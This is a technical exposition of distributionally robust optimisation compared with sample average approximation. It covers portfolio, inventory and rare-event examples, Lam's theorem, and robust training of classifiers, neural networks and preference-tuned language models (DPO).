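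### An investor with ten assets

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn simulated a market of ten assets, in which each asset's return is the sum of a normally distributed factor common to all ten and another of its own. The average return rises in steps of 3 percentage points, from 3 per cent for the first asset to 30 per cent for the tenth, and the risk rises with it. The investor minimises the expected loss plus ten times its CVaR for the worst 20 per cent of outcomes. They drew 200 data sets at each sample size (30, 300 and 3,000 returns).

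The average out-of-sample cost was lowest at an intermediate radius, and reliability approached 100 per cent near that radius. A radius of zero gives SAA's portfolio and a very large one gives equal shares regardless of the data, so the robust portfolio at the intermediate radius did better on average than both.

A real investor would not know which radius gives the lowest out-of-sample cost, so a second experiment used hold-out or five-fold cross-validation to choose it from the data. It also included a rival robust method, based on the joint goodness-of-fit test by Bertsimas and colleagues, with the size of its ambiguity set tuned in the same way. The Wasserstein portfolios still tended to have lower out-of-sample costs than those from either SAA or the test-based method. SAA's estimated costs were too low, especially with few returns, while the true cost of both kinds of robust portfolio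 was often below the estimate.

In a third version, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn picked each set's size by evaluating every candidate size on 200,000 extra draws from the true distribution. The resulting curves show the lowest cost that any tuning rule could reach with each type of set, not the cost an investor should expect.

The problem probably suits robust optimisation for two reasons. First, with 30 returns, the worst fifth is only six observations, and all ten weights depend heavily on them. Second, a larger radius pushes the portfolio towards equal shares, which is sensible when every asset has a positive average return and some risk of its own. The same push could hurt performance in a market with one clearly superior asset.

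### Baselines that are too easy to beat

A robust method can look good because of the baseline it is compared with. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* considers a clothing firm that buys material and makes some garments before it knows demand, and can make more afterwards at extra cost. The firm has ten demand observations. It uses either a set of distributions with a known mean absolute deviation or a type-2 Wasserstein ball with a radius of $0.1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.03, whatever the true distribution. The baseline is a policy by Long and Gui that is optimal if demand is uniform between 0 and 1.

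When demand really was uniform, profit was noticeably lower with the mean-absolute-deviation set than with the baseline, while the Wasserstein ball led to nearly the same decisions as the baseline. When demand was lognormal with almost the same mean and variance, both robust methods earned more than the baseline. The gap was largest when demand followed a beta distribution. In that case, if late production cost an extra 0.1 per unit, both methods earned about 141 per cent more than the baseline. Waste per unit of demand served was 67 per cent lower with the Wasserstein ball and 77 per cent lower with the mean-absolute-deviation set.

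However, average demand under that beta distribution is 0.29, while Long and Gui's policy is based on an average of 0.5. Any method that used the ten observations would have reflected this difference, including SAA, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment therefore supports using data over assuming a distribution, but gives little evidence on whether robustness adds any benefit. Every sample also had ten observations, so the results don't show how the ranking changes with more data.

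In *Scenario-based Regularization*, Fonseca and Junca (2025) compare their method with SAA for a shop that sells five products with skewed, positively correlated demands. A type-1 Wasserstein ball would give the same orders as SAA, as it did for the shop with one product, and the type-2 problem is hard to solve. They instead add a penalty to SAA's average cost, based on how steeply the cost changes with demand at 5 or 15 representative observations. For this shop, the cost changes faster with demand when demand exceeds the order than when it falls short, so the penalty favours larger orders.

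They drew 200 data sets of 50 observations and evaluated the orders on 100,000 further outcomes. In the great majority of data sets, the penalised orders had a lower expected cost than SAA's. These orders also had a smaller gap between the expected cost and the CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. Using 15 representative observations worked better than using 5.

But for each data set, Fonseca and Junca used the penalty size with the lowest *true* expected cost. A penalty close to zero gives SAA's orders, so the chosen one could hardly do worse than SAA on that measure. The result shows that a helpful penalty existed for most samples, but not that a shop could have found it. The smaller gap in the tail is better evidence, because they did not select the penalty for that directly. It would also have been useful to test adding a few per cent to every SAA order, since the penalty works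 by raising orders.

They also tried the method on real share prices. They fitted portfolios of 23 large American companies to daily returns from 2021, placed the penalty at the worst market days of 2020, and tested the portfolios on 2022. Over the range of penalty sizes, the best version compared well with a type-2 Wasserstein ball and clearly beat SAA. They repeated this for the crash of 2008, fitting to 2007 and taking bad days from 2006, when no daily loss reached 2 per cent. Here the type-2 ball did best, although the penalty still improved on SAA. The two cases suggest that the choice of bad days matters a lot. But they cover only two test years, and comparing whole curves does not show which penalty size an investor would have picked beforehand.

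### When a rare event matters

Robustness can make a large difference when a rare event has serious consequences that the decision-maker can describe in advance. A good test is Kleywegt and Shapiro's problem with three decisions, in which SAA never finds the best one from 50 observations or fewer. The first decision earns 1 normally and loses 200 if the event occurs, the second always earns nothing, and the third loses 2 normally and earns 100 if the event occurs. When the event has probability 1/101, SAA's regret is 0.99 on every sample of 50.

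Suppose the decision-maker instead uses a contamination set, which puts 3 per cent of the probability on the worst outcome for each decision. About 61 per cent of samples of 50 do not contain the event. The first decision looks profitable on these samples, but a 3 per cent chance of losing 200 gives it a worst-case expected loss of about 5, so the decision-maker takes the second. In another 30 per cent of samples, the event occurs once. The third decision then gains 0.04 on average, but putting an extra 3 per cent of the probability on losing 2 cancels that gain, so the decision-maker again takes the second. The robust method chooses wrongly only in the 9 per cent of samples where the event occurs at least twice, and its average regret is 0.09.

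The same set does badly if the event is rarer. With a probability of 1/1,001, the first decision is best and earns 0.80 on average. The robust method still rejects it on every sample, and its regret is about 0.80. SAA picks it whenever the sample lacks the event, which is 95 per cent of the time, so its average regret is 0.13. Fifty observations are too few to distinguish the two cases reliably. The choice therefore depends on outside knowledge about how rare the event is, or on how harmful a loss of 200 would be.

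### Why large samples favour SAA

Lam's theorem, by which robustness cannot beat SAA to leading order in smooth problems, compares the sampling error in the decision with the shift that robustness adds. Let $\lambda$ measure the amount of robustness. For a Wasserstein ball it is the radius, and for a phi-divergence set it is the square root of the radius. At $\lambda=0$ the method is SAA, and $\lambda$ goes to zero as $N$ grows. With one decision variable, the key assumption is that

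$$\hat x_\lambda - x^* \approx \frac{Y}{\sqrt N} + \lambda K.$$

Here $Y$ is a normal variable with mean zero, which represents the luck of the sample, and $K$ is a fixed number that gives the direction and speed at which robustness moves the decision. If $H$ is the curvature of the expected cost at its minimum, the regret is approximately

$$\frac H2\left(\frac{Y}{\sqrt N}+\lambda K\right)^2.$$

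What happens next depends on how fast $\lambda$ shrinks compared with $1/\sqrt N$:

- If $\lambda$ shrinks faster, the shift becomes negligible beside the sampling error. Multiplied by $N$, the regret has the same limiting distribution as SAA's, $\tfrac12HY^2$, so robustness makes no difference to leading order.
- If $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly, the shift dominates and the regret is about $\tfrac12H\lambda^2K^2$. With $\lambda = N^{-1/4}$, for instance, the regret falls like $1/\sqrt N$, whereas SAA's falls like $1/N$.
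- If $\lambda = a/\sqrt N$, the shift and the sampling error are of similar size. The regret times $N$ approaches

$$\tfrac12HY^2+\tfrac12Ha^2K^2+HaKY.$$

SAA's regret is the first term alone. The robust decision adds the second term, which is a positive constant, and the third, which averages zero for any given size of $Y$ because $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely. The second term therefore raises the average regret, and the third makes the regret more variable. Lam states the result as second-order stochastic dominance, meaning that the expected value of any increasing convex function of the regret is at least as high for the robust decision as for SAA.

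The radii that make a promise reliable usually belong to the last case. In the earlier example of exponential demand with mean 50, the shop's best order is 69.3. In a large sample, the SAA order has a standard error of $86.6/\sqrt N$. A chi-squared radius of $2.71/N$, which makes the promise hold about 95 per cent of the time, raises the order by about $73.9/\sqrt N$. This increases the expected regret from $75/N$ to about $130/N$. With 100 records, the regret rises from 0.75 to 1.30 a day on a cost of about 70, while the variance of the daily cost is 14 per cent lower at the shifted order. A shop might well accept the higher average cost in exchange for the lower variance.

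Lam's theorem still allows the robust decision to beat SAA on some data sets. In this example, the robust order is closer to 69.3 whenever the SAA order is too low by more than half the shift, which happens in about a third of samples. That share approaches one half as the shift gets smaller. A study that only counts wins can therefore show the two methods as nearly tied, although the robust one costs more on average.

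### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem does not rule out gains that shrink faster than $1/N$, which can still matter when $N$ is small. Lam mentions inventory methods called operational statistics, which can beat SAA at every sample size when the shop knows which family the demand distribution belongs to. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of decision variables, so it does not cover problems with about as many variables as observations. In such problems, a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero can help a great deal if most of the true coefficients are zero, and optimising over some Wasserstein sets is equivalent to adding such a penalty.

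The theorem also requires smoothness. In some problems without it, SAA's regret falls only like $1/\sqrt N$ and a chi-squared set can do better, as in the example Duchi and Namkoong constructed. The rare-event problem above also falls outside the theorem, because it has only three possible decisions. The theorem is about regret and doesn't address whether a promise holds. Lam accepts that someone may want a reliable upper bound when the stakes are high.

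Another exception occurs when $K$ is zero, as when guessing the centre of a symmetric distribution. Robustness then does not move the decision in any systematic direction, and we cannot tell from the leading terms whether the robust decision does better.

### When robustness lowers the average cost

The value of robustification is how much a robust method lowers the expected out-of-sample cost compared with SAA, and it can be negative. According to Gotoh and colleagues, Anderson and Philpott studied this value for convex quadratic costs in 2020 and found conditions on the true distribution and the ambiguity set under which the robust decision does better.

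Guessing a number under squared error illustrates what such a condition can look like. As before, let the outcome have mean $\mu$ and variance $s$. A slightly robust reweighting method approximately minimises the average cost plus a small multiple $k$ of its variance. This moves the guess from the sample mean towards the longer tail of the sample, by about $2k\,m_3$, where $m_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the sample mean. The expected regret then becomes approximately

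$$\frac sN+\frac{4k\kappa}{N}+4k^2\,\mathbb{E}[m_3^2], \qquad \kappa=\mathbb{E}[(\xi-\mu)^4]-3s^2.$$

The number $\kappa$ is zero for a normal distribution, positive for many heavy-tailed distributions and negative for light-tailed ones such as the uniform. For small $k$ the middle term has the largest effect, so a little robustness helps if $\kappa$ is negative and hurts if it is positive.

If demand is exponential, for example, a sample with one huge value has too high a mean and an unusually long upper tail. The robust guess moves up from a mean that is already too high. If demand is uniform, a sample whose mean is too high tends to have most of its values near the top and a few spread out below. The robust guess moves down, which corrects part of the error.

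The gain for a uniform distribution can be large. At a big enough radius, the robust guess is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations, which minimises the largest squared error. If the distribution has width 1, the expected regret of this guess is

$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(N+2)},$$

compared with $1/(12N)$ for the sample mean. It is 29 per cent lower with five observations and 94 per cent lower with 100. But if the outcome is normal, the midpoint of 100 observations has about nine times the regret of their mean. Someone who does not know how heavy the tails are cannot tell beforehand whether the same large radius will be a bargain or a mistake.

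### Planning for a favourable distribution

Where caution raises the expected cost, a little optimism may lower it. Gotoh and colleagues define distributionally optimistic optimisation by turning the opponent in their penalty version of the robust problem into a helper:

$$\min_x\,\min_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)]+\frac1{|\delta|}\,D(Q,\hat P_N)\Big\},$$

with a negative $\delta$. The helper chooses the distribution that makes the decision cheapest, but pays a penalty for moving away from the empirical one. For smooth problems, the decision changes gradually as $\delta$ passes through zero from caution to optimism.

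As in the robust version, the shift in the average decision raises the expected cost only in proportion to $\delta^2$. Changing $\delta$ also changes how much the decision varies between samples and how much that variation adds to the expected cost. This second effect is proportional to $\delta/N$ and normally has opposite signs for caution and optimism. Unless it is exactly zero, either the robust or the optimistic model therefore has a lower expected cost than SAA when $\delta$ is small enough.

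The best setting is of order $1/N$ and gives a saving of order $1/N^2$. This saving is compatible with Lam's theorem, which concerns the terms of order $1/N$.

When the best setting is optimistic, it lowers the cost but increases sensitivity to errors in the distribution. For smooth phi-divergences, this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the cost. Optimism raises this variance, and robustness lowers it, by an amount proportional to the size of $\delta$. The best optimistic setting therefore increases sensitivity by order $1/N$ and reduces the cost by order $1/N^2$.

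They illustrate this with a seller who buys at 9 and sells at 10, using 5,000 simulated data sets of 30 demands each. With probability 0.9, demand is 250 plus an exponential amount with mean 10. Otherwise, it is 250 minus an exponential amount with mean 60. They report an average profit of 189 for SAA and 193 for the best optimistic setting. Every robust setting did worse than SAA.

The size of this gain is doubtful, though. With these parameters the best possible order is 250, which earns 190.9 on average, so no method can have a true average of 193. SAA's result also depends on how ties are broken, because with 30 records any order between the third and fourth smallest demands is optimal. Always taking the lower one earns about 184 on average and always taking the higher one about 188.5, a difference as large as the reported gain.

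Choosing $\delta$ is also difficult. Gotoh and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the best $\delta$ in 500 data sets. With 15 observations, the estimate had the correct sign only 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With 30 observations, it had the correct sign 88 per cent of the time. A seller who wrongly chooses optimism loses some profit and becomes more exposed to errors in the distribution.

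### Could any other method beat SAA?

Lam compared SAA with variations on it, whereas Yang and Yuan (2026), in *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, compare it with every possible way of turning data into a decision. They study problems with linear rewards, in which the user picks a vector $w$ from a bounded convex set to maximise $w\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is the unknown mean of the outcomes. SAA replaces $\mu$ with the sample mean. Their benchmark is the minimax regret, the lowest worst-case expected regret that any method can guarantee over the distributions near a given one.

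How fast regret can fall depends on the shape of the convex set near the best decision. The sample mean has an error of about $1/\sqrt N$. Where the boundary curves smoothly, regret grows with the square of this error, so the rate is $1/N$. If two corners are equally good and the error determines which one is chosen, regret is proportional to the error and the rate is $1/\sqrt N$. At some unusual points, regret grows with the fourth power of the error, so the rate is $1/N^2$. When the outcomes are normal, SAA achieves the best possible rate in each of these cases. In the smooth case, it also matches the best possible constant.

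SAA's regret can shrink more slowly than the best achievable rate if the true distribution may differ slightly from the reference one. Yang and Yuan allow any distribution within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of order $1/N$ from the reference. They show that with Laplace tails, which fall off exponentially, and fourth-power regret, the minimax rate is still $1/N^2$, but SAA's worst-case rate is only $1/N$.

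A rough calculation explains the gap. Under the reference distribution, an outcome of size $N$ has probability about $e^{-N}$. Raising that probability to $1/N^2$ adds about $1/N$ to the divergence, which is within the limit. One of the $N$ observations is then this large with probability about $1/N$, and when it is, it alone moves the sample mean by about 1. The regret in such a sample does not shrink as $N$ grows, so the expected regret is at least of order $1/N$.

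Limiting extreme values before averaging restores the best rate, and the user does not need to know the reference distribution to do so. It protects the estimate from freak observations by reducing their influence. Most ambiguity sets, though also considered robust, work in nearly the opposite way. A reweighting set, for example, often gives more weight to the observations with the highest costs, to protect the decision from bad outcomes. If a shop truncated its record of 110 customers, it would have a steadier estimate but no warning about busy days.

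Yang and Yuan conclude that no ranking of methods holds in every problem. They cite Jiang and Pananjady (2026), who found that SAA can be substantially worse than the best method at realistic sample sizes, even in smooth problems. They also cite Lam and Wang (2026) on side information, which can improve on SAA to leading order if it is correct and relevant.

### A test protocol

Since theory cannot rank the methods for a particular problem, the user has to test them. The following steps avoid most of the weaknesses in the experiments above:

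1. Fix the sample size, the cost measure, the candidate radii and the tuning rule before looking at any test results.
2. Include SAA, a plain regulariser and a simple rule that needs no tuning. For a portfolio, the regulariser could be a penalty on the squared weights and the simple rule equal weights. For a shop, they could be a fixed buffer on top of SAA's order and a constant order.
3. Tune every method on the training data alone, with the same effort. Keep the test data out of both fitting and tuning, and if conditions may change over time, take them from a later period.
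4. Evaluate all methods on the same test outcomes and analyse the differences in cost, so that shared good and bad luck cancels out.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on many data sets, from a simulator or from successive stretches of a long record.
6. Report cost, variability and reliability separately.

Even with paired comparisons, the test may need a lot of data. If the five recorded demands are equally likely, an order of 87.5 costs the shop an average of 7.5 more a day than an order of 50. It costs 37.5 more on each ordinary day and saves 112.5 on a busy one, so the standard deviation of the daily difference is 60. The shop would need about 256 test days before the average difference was twice its standard error.

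Variability can mean either how much the expected cost of the chosen decision differs between data sets or how much the cost of a given decision varies from day to day. Lam argues that day-to-day variation matters little if the user will apply a decision many times, because it averages out, and that anyone who dislikes it should include that dislike in the cost function. Gotoh and colleagues give it much more weight, partly because it measures sensitivity to a wrong distribution. A shop that opens every day has less reason to worry about daily variation than a firm that makes one large investment, so it is best to report both kinds of variability.

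A comparison should report the average predicted cost alongside reliability, because any method can be reliable if it predicts a very high cost. The fairest comparison is with SAA after adding a constant to its predicted cost, chosen so that SAA is as reliable as the robust method.

For the shop, the table compares SAA, a contamination set with 10 per cent distrust, and the constant order from classical robust optimisation. The results cover all 3,125 possible five-day samples, again with the five demands equally likely and demand known to lie between 20 and 110.

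| Method | Average true cost | Standard deviation between samples | Average promise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 54.5 | 6.9 | 33.9 | 12% |
| Contamination set, 10% | 54.8 | 4.6 | 45.1 | 24% |
| Always order 87.5 | 55.5 | 0 | 67.5 | 100% |

SAA's order is cheaper than the contamination set's in 38 per cent of samples, more expensive in 18 per cent, and the same in the rest. Their average costs differ by only 0.3 a day, though, because SAA's bad orders cost more than the contamination set's. The constant order ignores the five records, so its cost is the same in every sample, and it is only 1 a day higher than SAA's average.

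## Robust training of machine-learning models

Training a machine-learning model is usually SAA under another name. The decision is the list of the model's parameters, $w$. Each outcome is an example, made up of an input $x$ (which here no longer stands for a decision), such as a photograph, and its correct label $y$. The cost is a loss $h(w;x,y)$ that is large when the model's prediction is poor. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on $N$ examples:

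$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(w;x_i,y_i).$$

The training loss is the promised cost, and the expected loss on new examples is the out-of-sample cost.

Researchers put ambiguity sets around training examples for two purposes. Some have few examples, like the shop with its five records, and expect new ones to come from the same distribution. Others expect the distribution to change, for instance because a hospital will use the model on different patients. Collecting more examples from the same source reduces sampling error but does not address a change in distribution. The radius should therefore shrink as $N$ grows if it is meant to cover sampling error, but not if it is meant to cover such a change.

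### Robust regression as penalised regression

Logistic regression predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum, $w\cdot x$. Its loss is

$$h(w;x,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big), \qquad m = y\,(w\cdot x).$$

The margin $m$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and large when it is also confident.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, put a type-1 Wasserstein ball around the training examples. Moving an example costs the distance between the old and new inputs, plus a charge $\kappa$ if its label flips. Suppose first that $\kappa$ is infinite, so that the opponent can change inputs but not labels. The worst case is then the average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope, as it was for the shop without a limit on demand. The slope of the loss in the margin is $-1/(1+e^m)$, which approaches −1 when the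 margin is very negative. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $\|w\|_*\,d$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. The steepest slope is therefore $\|w\|_*$, and the robust problem is

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}\big)+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*.$$

This is ordinary training plus a norm penalty on the coefficients, which statisticians had long used against overfitting. The radius is the weight of the penalty, and the distance determines its form. If the distance measures a move by its largest change in any feature, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which tends to set many of them to zero.

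With only two training examples, an input of 1 with label +1 and an input of −1 with label −1, ordinary training keeps increasing the weight $w$ because the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ keeps falling towards zero. With a radius of 0.1, the robust objective is $\log(1+e^{-w})+0.1w$, which is lowest at $w=\log 9$, or about 2.2. The worst-case expected loss there is about 0.33.

Linear regression works in a similar way. It predicts a number $y$ by $w\cdot x$, and moving the input by $d$ changes the error by at most $\|w\|_*\,d$. For squared error and a type-2 ball, again with fixed labels, Kuhn and colleagues give the worst case as

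$$\left(\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2}+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\right)^2.$$

The link between robustness and penalties predates Wasserstein sets. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces it to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who in 1997 derived a penalty for least squares by assuming the worst-case error in the data matrix.

The assumption that no example changes its label is a strong one, because it means every distribution in the ball has the same share of +1 labels as the training data. If 55 of 100 training labels are +1 but the true share is 50 per cent, no radius is large enough to include the true distribution, and the two-line coverage proof does not apply. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret an infinite $\kappa$ as a belief that labels contain no errors, which they consider unrealistic in most applications.

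With a finite $\kappa$, the opponent can also flip labels. Flipping the label of an example with margin $m_i$ raises its loss by exactly $m_i$, so the worst case becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\;\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[h(w;x_i,y_i)+\max(0,\,m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big].$$

The new term penalises very confident predictions even when they are correct, because a wrong label would make them expensive.

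Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues tested this version with $\kappa=1$ in 100 simulated runs with ten features. As the radius grew, accuracy on new examples rose until the guarantee held in nearly every run, and then fell. The radius at which the guarantee held in 95 per cent of runs was about 0.2 with 10 examples, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. It shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, faster than in the portfolio experiment.

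On real data, the gains in accuracy were small. After training on 1,000 digits, ordinary logistic regression distinguished handwritten fours from nines with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.6 per cent for the penalised version and 95.1 per cent for the robust version. Differences in the worst losses were larger. On a breast-cancer data set, the CVaR of the loss was 20.3 for ordinary regression, 1.3 with the penalty and 0.9 with the robust method, so the penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In the simulations and on the patient data, the training and test examples came from the same source. The results therefore support robustness as a correction for small samples but don't test it against a changed distribution.

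### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to protect a model against inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. For each training example, the programmer searches for the small change to the input that raises the loss most, and then trains on the altered input:

$$\min_w\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;h(w;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

This is the robust problem for a type-∞ Wasserstein ball with fixed labels, in which no example may move further than $\varepsilon$. With a type-1 ball, the search for each example is similar, but a penalty of $\lambda\|\delta_i\|$ replaces the limit.

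For logistic regression, the most damaging alteration lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, so the loss becomes $\log(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_*})$. The penalty is now inside the loss, which matters when the model can fit all the data. With the two examples above and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the altered inputs are 0.9 and −0.9. A large $w$ still classifies both correctly, so the weight again grows without limit and the worst-case loss falls towards zero. The type-1 ball prevented this because it allowed a few examples to move across the boundary.

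A neural network's loss is generally not convex in the input, so programmers usually look for the worst alteration approximately, by following the gradient of the loss. For a small $\varepsilon$, the highest loss is about

$$h(w;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x h(w;x_i,y_i)\big\|_*.$$

The penalty thus depends on how steeply the loss changes with the input. In *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) show that, for a broad class of losses, Wasserstein robustness is asymptotically equivalent to a gradient penalty of this kind. This equivalence is approximate, whereas the result for logistic regression is exact.

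The same formula can be used to defend against altered inputs or to correct for sampling error. The defence prepares the model for a changed distribution, so $\varepsilon$ should match the size of the alterations someone might make. That size does not depend on the number of training examples, so it may be far too large or too small to correct for sampling error.

### When every training loss is near zero

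A large neural network can often fit every training example. Reweighting the examples then has almost no effect on the objective. For any weights that are non-negative and sum to one,

$$0\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\,h_i\;\le\;\max_i h_i.$$

If no training example has a loss above 0.001, no reweighting of the examples can raise the average loss above 0.001, however large the radius. The variance penalty is also close to zero, because losses that are all near zero hardly vary. A network that has memorised its examples therefore gets about the same worst-case loss as one that has learned a general rule. The shop was in the same position when it had one day of records and expected a cost of zero.

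A Wasserstein ball does not have this limitation if it is large enough to reach inputs that the network gets wrong. In the example with two inputs, an adversarial radius of 0.1 was too small to do so.

### Group-robust training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, encountered the zero-loss problem when they tried to make networks reliable for rare kinds of example. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well by recognising the background, but it then fails on waterbirds over land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

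They divided the data into groups, such as waterbirds over land, and let the ambiguity set contain every mixture of the groups. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group:

$$\min_w\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\text{ in group }g}h(w;x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. The training data must include each example's group, but the network does not see it when making predictions.

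Their other data sets were CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men, and MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Regularisation | Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
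| Standard | Worst group | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on squared weights | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty on squared weights | Worst group | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Worst group | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both ordinary training and distributionally robust optimisation fitted at least 99 per cent of the training examples, even in the worst group. The robust objective made almost no difference to worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it added 17 percentage points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. The gain probably arose because many parameter settings fit all the training examples, and the two methods reached different ones.

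A much stronger penalty, or stopping the training early, kept the networks from fitting every training example, so some training errors remained. Training on the average loss put those errors in the rare group, while group-robust training spread them more evenly. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not. The improvement came with lower average accuracy. Compared with standard training on the average loss, group-robust training with early stopping lowered it from 97.3 to 93.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 94.8 to 91.8 on CelebA.

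The maximum over groups prepares the model for a change in how common each group is. It does not correct for having few examples within a group, so the method also needs strong regularisation. Even with this regularisation, accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points lower on new examples than in training for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant that the user tunes. This correction for sampling error shrinks as the number of examples in the group grows.

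Later work has kept the basic method and addressed its limits. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a low training loss in a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new examples. It also stresses that the method needs group labels for all training and validation examples, and these labels often don't exist. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds ambiguity sets that allow the distribution within a group to change, as well as the mix of groups.

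Group-robust training also no longer gives the best results. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) instead penalises the network's internal representation of its inputs. In its comparison, which included group-robust training, this method had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other data sets. The comparison used worst-group accuracy to choose every method's settings, so it still needed group labels. All these results concern a change in the mix of groups.

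### Tuning language models on preferences

Developers tune language models on comparisons, in which a person or another model has marked one of two responses to a prompt as better. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\pi_w(y|x)$ be the probability that the tuned model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ the probability before tuning. DPO uses the loss of logistic regression, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, with the margin

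$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_w(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\beta$ a positive constant. The loss falls when tuning makes the preferred response relatively more likely.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, put a separate chi-squared set around each comparison. Suppose a fraction $q$ of judgements favours the first response. The opponent may replace $q$ with any probability $p$ that satisfies

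$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho,$$

but cannot change the prompts or responses. It moves $p$ against the model's current preference by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, as far as the limits of 0 and 1 allow. If nine judgements in ten favour the first response and $\rho=0.1$, the opponent lowers $q$ from 0.9 to about 0.81, and the best margin falls from 2.2 to 1.4.

With a single yes-or-no judgement, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the opponent cannot move it at all. The method is then plain DPO.

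Kim and colleagues applied the method to a maternal health programme run by the charity ARMMAN in India. The programme can make 210 calls a week to a population of 2,100 mothers. A health worker states a priority in words, and the language model writes a formula that scores which mothers to call. The training data were 9,500 comparisons for 190 such requests, and GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, judged each pair ten times. The baselines were plain DPO, an earlier robust version called DrDPO with a Kullback-Leibler set, and DLM, in which the larger model Gemini 2.0 repeatedly revises its own formula without tuning.

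In the table, the reward measures the resulting call plans against human-written formulas. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini chose a plan over the one from the preferred formula in the test data.

| Method | Reward | Reward, 30% label noise | Win rate | Win rate, 30% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DrDPO | 5,480 | 5,675 | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| Robust, $\rho=0.008$ | 5,531 | 5,833 | 14.2% | 14.9% |
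| Robust, $\rho=0.03$ | 5,558 | 5,791 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Robust, $\rho=0.1$ | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| Robust, $\rho=0.3$ | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| DLM | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |

The new method earned a higher reward than both tuned baselines at every radius, but its win rates were mixed. Adding noise unexpectedly raised the reward of every tuned model. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise acted as a regulariser. If so, a plain regulariser might have done as well as the ambiguity set, but the experiment did not include one. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a workshop version of this work, used a different language model. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and the robust method won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent noise, plain DPO won 45.0 per cent and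 the robust method won 63.9 per cent.

A second experiment used UltraFeedback, a general data set of 60,000 comparisons, with a reward model (a network trained to score responses) supplying the preferences. GPT-4o-mini rated the robust models below plain DPO without noise and at 30 per cent noise, and above it only at 60 per cent, with win rates of 28.0 to 29.0 against 27.0. Flipping 60 per cent of the labels makes them favour the worse response on average and puts every $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6. At $\rho=0.1$ the opponent can then move any $q$ past 0.5, so the best margin is zero for every pair and tuning would ideally leave the model unchanged. The robust models did better at this noise level because they learned less from misleading data.

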